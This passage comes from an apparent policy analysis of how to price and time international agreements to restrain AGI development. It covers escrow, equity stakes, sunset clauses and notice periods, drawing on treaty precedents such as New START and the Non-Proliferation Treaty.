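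Payments should be more frequent when progress is fast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, more than three doublings would pass before a yearly reading changed the fee, so quarterly readings would be safer. A cap also makes sense, since the buyer in the example should never pay more than the 120 units it would lose. Argentina's warrants capped payments at 48% of their face value.

### Whether anyone would pay after AGI

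The most important payment in the mixed contract is due when AGI arrives, which may also be when the buyer has the least reason to pay. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that in agreements of this kind between great powers, once one side is confident it could take most resources for itself, it has a strong reason to break its word. Sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter a state that could gain a decisive advantage over everyone who might punish it.

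Doubts like these can prevent a deal. The seller wants 100 units on arrival, and the buyer would promise at most 120. If the seller thinks the buyer is 50% likely to keep the promise, it wants a promise of 200, which the buyer would be more tempted to break. Even a buyer who intends to pay in full can satisfy the seller only if the seller thinks payment is at least 83% likely.

Forethought is more hopeful about an agreement to share future resources. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of dominating the other, with 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, it would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble, and an equal split would give it about 5,000. Both gain from the split even if they agree on the odds. The gain from a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, from 98% of the total at even odds to 9% when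 one side has a 99% chance, so the two powers should agree early.

Forethought accepts that signing early does not guarantee the later transfer. One remedy is for both powers to grow in step, so that cheating stays too risky for either. Other remedies are AI systems that enforce the terms against their own builders, or a joint force that AI controls. Growing in step is the most believable because it doesn't depend on untried technology, but secret development could defeat it. Forethought is fairly unsure whether such a deal could hold, though more hopeful than not. Its hope depends on the two powers having similar strength, so it gives a latecomer little reassurance.

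A seller with less power should try to collect before AGI arrives, or hold something that the buyer cannot easily take back.

Prepayment is safest for the seller because the money arrives while the buyer still needs the seller's cooperation. But it gives the seller no further reason to keep its promise, and the amount can't be adjusted in response to later news. Instalments that rise with an index of AI progress partly solve both problems.

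The buyer could also place the money in escrow until the trigger. Escrow has worked between enemies. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, and Algeria released the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. The trigger was easy to verify, and the exchange was over within hours. An AI escrow might last for decades, and a government could freeze it before the trigger, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022. Forethought adds that escrow can't hold wealth that nobody owns yet, so it can secure a payment out of today's economy but not a share of what AGI creates.

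Equity stakes can provide that share. A 5% holding in AI companies would be worth 50 units if AGI made them worth 1,000, and 500 if it made them worth 10,000. But the shares depend on the law of the country where the companies operate, and its government could tax, dilute or seize them. They also give the seller a reason to want those companies to reach AGI, which conflicts with the purpose of a restraint agreement.

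In discussing private deals, Forethought also warns that recipients might sell their shares too soon. In the 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, and most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. A leader who expects to lose office soon might sell a country's shares just as cheaply, so the contract should forbid their sale for a long period.

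A buyer could combine these methods. Of the 50 units that the mixed contract promises on arrival, it might pay 30 in instalments as the index rose and put 20 in escrow. After AGI, the seller would then depend only on the escrow holder's goodwill. But if progress stopped just short of AGI, the buyer would already have paid some or all of the 30.

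## Setting how long the commitment lasts

Most of the prices so far are for permanent restraint. Governments seldom make permanent commitments on anything this important, and a shorter commitment costs much less. The parties could agree to a sunset clause, which ends the commitment on a set date unless they renew it. They could plan from the start for a series of renewable terms. Or they could keep the commitment in place until developers meet agreed safety conditions, however long that takes.

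### What a five-year term costs

Suppose the leading state is considering a five-year commitment, its median estimate for the arrival of AGI is ten years away, and its discount rate is 3%. How much the state would give up by committing depends on what everyone else does during those five years.

If everyone pauses and later resumes where they stopped, the state's chance at AGI is worth 69.8 units on the day the term ends, just as it is today. Discounted over five years, that is 69.8 × e^(−0.03 × 5), or 60.1 units. The delay has cost the state 9.7 units. For a term of T years and a permanent price of P, the price is

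P × (1 − e^(−rT)).

If rivals continue and the first to arrive takes the whole prize, the state may also lose its chance altogether. There is a 71% probability that AGI has not arrived after five years, so what the state keeps is worth 71% of 60.1 units, or 42.5. The price is the difference between 69.8 and 42.5, about 27 units:

P × (1 − e^(−(λ + r)T)).

The promise puts the leading state in the same position as the latecomer in the running example, since both must wait five years before they can win anything. Even 27 is probably too low, because the state would fall behind while its rivals kept working. If it then needed another five years to catch up, its price would be 44.

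| Median arrival time | Chance that AGI would have arrived within five years | Price if everyone pauses | Price if rivals continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82% | 13 | 78 |
| 5 years | 50% | 11 | 47 |
| 10 years | 29% | 9.7 | 27 |
| 25 years | 13% | 6.7 | 12 |

Negotiators who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on the price of a short universal pause, but they will find it much harder to agree on a price for one party stopping alone.

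Longer universal pauses cost more, but the price rises slowly with length. A ten-year pause costs 18 units, and a pause has to last 23 years to cost half as much as a permanent one. The yearly fee is 2.1 units however long the pause lasts, because each year of delay costs the state the same amount.

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 10% lowers the payment the leading state would want for permanent restraint from 70 units to 41, but raises the payment it would want for a five-year pause from 9.7 to 16. A more impatient government values the distant payoff less but minds a delay more. Buyers can therefore get better value from such a government by asking for a long commitment, although its successors are most likely to resent a commitment of that kind.

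For the latecomer, the details of the pause matter more than its length. If the latecomer has to stop where it is, it loses about 6 units from a five-year universal pause. If the agreement freezes only the frontier and lets the latecomer use the five years to reach it, the latecomer gains 18 units and should be willing to make concessions to get the agreement. But if chips and algorithms improve so much during the pause that the median time to AGI is two years when the pause ends, and the latecomer is still five years behind, it loses 30 units.

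### Why states choose agreements that end

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that a limited term can make a promise more believable when nobody knows who will gain from it later. A state that might be badly off under the terms in ten years has a reason to keep them for five but may have none to keep them forever. Diplomats, by contrast, often assume that a permanent promise is the most serious kind.

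Her best example is coffee, whose exporters wanted quotas in 1962 to support the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A permanent division would have been nearly impossible to negotiate, so the countries agreed on a limited term and divided the market again in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the quota fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last. Latecomers to AI are in much the same position as the African producers were.

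Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, which eventually included 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Separate teams coded the problem each agreement addressed and the provisions it contained, so that a coder's view of one would not influence the other. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, which usually meant that outside events could greatly change how the members shared the gains. In an earlier version of the sample, described in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), the figure was 66% overall and 68% for security, based on only 25 security agreements.

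The typical international agreement has an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have one. *Networked Nonproliferation*, by Onderco, cites figures from Koremenos showing that about half of security agreements do too, with an average term of five years. Koremenos's 2005 study found that states choose limited terms more often when they face more uncertainty or dislike risk more, and less often when limited terms are burdensome.

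AI restraint clearly counts as uncertain. But the data show what states choose and are weaker evidence of what works, and they leave out negotiations that failed. The end of an AI agreement could also start a race, which would be much worse than what most of the states in the sample faced when an agreement lapsed, such as a fall in coffee prices.

Her theory also holds that states benefit from renegotiating only if they learn something during the term, which they may not do with AI. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* argues that random variation in results makes such learning less likely. Five years without an incident under a halt would be weak evidence that AGI had become safe to build.

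Limiting an agreement's duration seems to speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. This supports Fearon's argument that states hold out longer when an agreement will bind them for longer. Permanent agreements may also cover harder subjects, so the end date probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

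### How four agreements handled their end dates

| Agreement | Term | Renewal | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until 31 December 1936 | Automatic, until a member gives notice | Two years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years | By majority vote | Three months |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years | Up to five more years | Three months |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Main limits for 10 to 15 years | None | None specified |

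The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave on the earliest possible date. Its navy had asked that autumn for designs for what became the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. The two-year notice period gave the other members useful time to respond, and they used part of it for a conference in London, but Japan left the conference in January 1936 and the treaty still ended.

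The first American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have made it permanent, but America's European allies objected. Germany worried about falling behind in technology. Switzerland said it could hardly make an endless commitment in a field that changed so quickly. Italy's representative warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset", and his government proposed renewable terms, with members free to leave at the end of each. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. Onderco reports that one explanation for the final figure of 25 years is that the nuclear age was barely that old.

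When the 25 years ended in 1995, the treaty required its members to extend it, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. By then the European allies had dropped their objections, partly because the United States had given them conventional arms and security guarantees. The opposition now came from non-aligned states, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. The members made the treaty permanent anyway, and those states lost a regular opportunity to press their complaint.

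The *New START Treaty* limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed an extension of no more than five years. The two countries agreed to extend it in February 2021, two days before the original term ended. In September 2025 Russia proposed keeping the main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

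Negotiators knew for five years when New START would expire and still had no successor ready. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the United States and Russia were still not talking. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

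The Iran deal had several end dates. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges for ten years and on its enriched uranium for 15. Some inspections were to last up to 25 years, and Iran's promise never to build a bomb had no end date. Supporters thought a long delay was worth having, especially with permanent inspections afterwards. Critics said Iran would get sanctions relief early and could then legally build a large enrichment industry. When President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, he called its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable".

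The deal collapsed before anyone could see which side was right. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, years before the main ones were due to end. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The interim agreement in June left the nuclear terms to 60 days of further talks (Lee, 2026, *Interim US-Iran deal leaves the thorniest issue still to be negotiated*).

The critics' argument still applies to AI. Suppose the latecomer does enough research during a five-year freeze to cut its catch-up time from five years to one. It would then be 12 units better off than without the freeze, even before receiving any money, and a payer would be funding a competitor.

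### Finke's proposal for AI

Finke considers how an AI agreement should end, which most proposals leave vague. In the agreement Finke has in mind, China and the NATO countries limit the computation used to train a model, and they cannot shut down each other's AI. Raising the limit in steps would relax the agreement gradually, and a high enough limit would end it.

Finke judges each possible condition for relaxing the limit by four criteria, ranked by importance. The first is accuracy, which means the condition tracks the real danger even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. The second is preservation of sovereignty, which means a state can still change its mind. The third is verifiability, which means everyone can tell whether the members have met the condition. The fourth is precedent, which means similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

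| Condition | Scores high on | Scores medium on | Scores low on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Verifiability | Accuracy, precedent | Sovereignty |
| Fixed time limit | Verifiability, precedent | Sovereignty | Accuracy |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Sovereignty | Precedent | Accuracy, verifiability |
| No AI-related incidents | Verifiability | Accuracy, sovereignty | Precedent |
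| A shared global AI project | Verifiability | Accuracy | Sovereignty, precedent |
| Progress in preparedness | Accuracy | Verifiability, sovereignty | Precedent |
| Conditions to be written later (accuracy and verifiability not rated) | Sovereignty | Precedent | Nothing |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. An absence of incidents gets a high score for verifiability, although Finke admits it can be unclear whether an AI or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately.

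Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high on accuracy. It is also close to what Scher and colleagues want before their halt ends. Their conditions, as quoted by Finke, include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Nobody yet knows how to write a test for preparedness. A council of experts could judge whether AI was safe enough, but a government that weighed the risks differently would see the council's verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

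Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members could not accept the organisation's proposals by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would put the limits in place first, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

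The plan is weakest when its members disagree. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by letting its 1995 conference decide only how long the extension would last.

Tying the commitment's end to safety conditions can also lower the price. If everyone pauses and the conditions have a constant chance of being met each year, with a median wait of 20 years, the leading state's price is 32 units, less than half the price of a permanent commitment. A government that fears AI would ask for less. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of catastrophe, racing was worth 35 units to the leading state. If AGI were safe after the wait, waiting for it would be worth 37 units today, so this government should accept the delay without payment. It would break even at a median wait of 23 years.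 This assumes that meeting the conditions makes AGI safe and that nobody declares them met too early.

### Whether five years and four months still make sense

Finke published the recommendation in July 2026, before AGI forecasts moved sharply earlier. If the arrival rates implied by the AI Futures Project's November forecasts stay constant, the chance that AGI would arrive within five years without restraint is between 85% and 99%, so a five-year commitment would almost certainly delay it. The expert panel's forecast implies a chance of about 10%. On that forecast, the commitment would probably expire before it had prevented anything, and most of its value would come from the chance of renewal.

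The price of a universal five-year pause differs relatively little between the forecasts, from about 6 units under the panel's forecast to about 14 under the earliest AI Futures one. If rivals continued, the price would range from 10 to 96 units.

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective the longer the commitment lasts. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years, so a limit that seems safe in the first year could permit AGI before the fifth.

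The proposed notice period is four months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The record construction time is about four months, and the largest centres are planned to take 12. Even if the outsider matched the record, a member that gave notice as soon as construction began could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, and Finke puts it at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements.

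The argument works only if members notice the construction at once. If they need two months to find it and agree on what it is, the outsider gets a two-month head start. The same trend in algorithms also weakens the link to construction times, because after a few years existing data centres might be big enough that the outsider wouldn't need a new one.

Other members want a notice period so that they have warning before one of them leaves. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that long notice periods encourage states to join, because they make a sudden opportunistic exit by another member less likely. If a treaty allows withdrawal but sets no notice period, international law requires 12 months' notice, as Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses*.

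If everyone else were still complying, a leading state would lose little by waiting 12 months, about 2.1 units with a ten-year median AGI timeline and 2.7 with a two-year median. If a rival were already racing, the leading state would lose 7 units at the ten-year median and 29 at the two-year median by waiting 12 months, or 2 and 11 by waiting four months. The agreement could therefore use two waiting periods: a year for a member that simply wants to leave, and a few weeks if inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to overtaking the members.

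A notice period also binds only a state that respects it. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 2003 it left again and argued that it had only one day of notice still to serve. (Finke's survey of treaties gives the notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three.)

### Why the last years are the hardest

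When a commitment has an end date, everyone knows when to be ready. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington Naval Treaty expired, so it must have designed them while the treaty was still in force. A government that expected an AI halt to end would also prepare in advance. It could store chips and plan its first large training run, perhaps without breaking any rules.

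The race would then start faster than without an agreement. If preparation cut the median time to AGI from ten years to two, the chance that AGI arrived in the first year after the halt would rise from 7% to 29%. Companies would also know exactly when to lobby against renewal.

The start of a pause can have the same effect. The Soviet Union proposed a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, and both sides rushed to carry out many tests before the halt began that autumn, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). The halt lasted nearly three years, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it was ready to explode the most powerful bomb in history within two months.

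Cheating also becomes more tempting as the end approaches, because the state has fewer payments left to lose. A leading state that receives 2.1 units a year stands to lose 9.7 units at the start of a five-year term, about 4 with two years left and about 1 with six months left. If a secret head start were worth 4 units, an illustrative figure, the state would keep its promise for roughly three years and break it in the last two.

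Its rival can do the same calculation. If each side expects the other to cheat in the last two years, each has a reason to cheat slightly earlier. In the simplest game theory models, this reasoning repeats back to the start, and neither side ever complies. Real agreements seldom break down completely in this way, since governments care about their reputations and may hope for renewal. But the final years are likely to be the hardest for inspectors, who could lose their powers at the same time. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran, less than two months before their right to do so was due to expire.

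### Remedies and what they cost

**Automatic renewal.** At the 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some states favoured rolling terms. In the "red-light" version, the treaty would continue from one period to the next unless a majority voted to stop it. In the "green-light" version, it would end unless a majority voted to continue. The red-light version is much safer for AI, because a quarrel or a missed deadline would leave the restraint in place. But it also means that states are selling more than five years of restraint. If the leading state expects an 80% chance of renewal at the end of every term and wants one lump sum to cover them all, its price for a universal pause rises from 9.7 to 31 units. A yearly fee avoids the need to price future renewals in advance, since the payments last as long as the restraint does.

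The members could extend the agreement by a year every year, so that five years always remained unless somebody objected. Every state would then have five years' warning before the agreement ended. But a government that wanted to leave would have to wait those five years, and it would probably refuse if it thought someone outside the agreement was about to build AGI.

Instead of 2.1 units a year, a payer could offer the leading state 11.3 units on the last day if inspectors had found no breach. The two offers are worth the same at signing, but with two years left the state would have 10.6 units to lose instead of 4, so a head start worth 4 units would no longer tempt it to break the commitment. The state would have to trust the payer for five years, so the money should go into escrow. A state that needed cash sooner would want a larger total.

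Ending the commitment gradually by raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, avoids a single day when everyone can start racing. Each step gives inspectors time to see how the new models behave. But each step also adds a date to argue about, and a state close to the frontier could prepare for the first large step just as it would for the end of a fixed term.

The agreement could limit preparation for future training by capping chip stocks and large data centres as well as training itself. This would address the problem most directly, but it is probably the most expensive remedy because hospitals and businesses need the same chips to run existing models. Inspectors would also struggle to tell a power plant built for future training from one built for ordinary use.

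**Duties that outlast the agreement.** Investment treaties often protect existing investors for years after the treaty ends. Lawyers confusingly call these provisions sunset clauses too, and Wu's *Strategized Exit* (2024) examines them in 473 treaties. An AI agreement could similarly require members to accept inspections and announce large training runs for two years after the limits end. This would be a small burden compared with further restraint, and it would give each government some warning of what the other was building, though it would not stop the other from building it. Wu also finds that long protection periods can work against their purpose, because they may benefit a host country whose reputation has improved. Negotiators therefore should not assume that a longer period always binds the state they are worried about.

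For a deal between the United States and China, the most promising arrangement is probably a five-year term that renews automatically, with yearly fees and part of the money held back until the end of each term. The members should decide on any change at least a year before a term ends, while they still have something to lose. A government that insists on a firm end date will reject this arrangement, and the others can then offer it a gradual exit. They should also pay it less, because they would be buying a delay and possibly a faster race afterwards.
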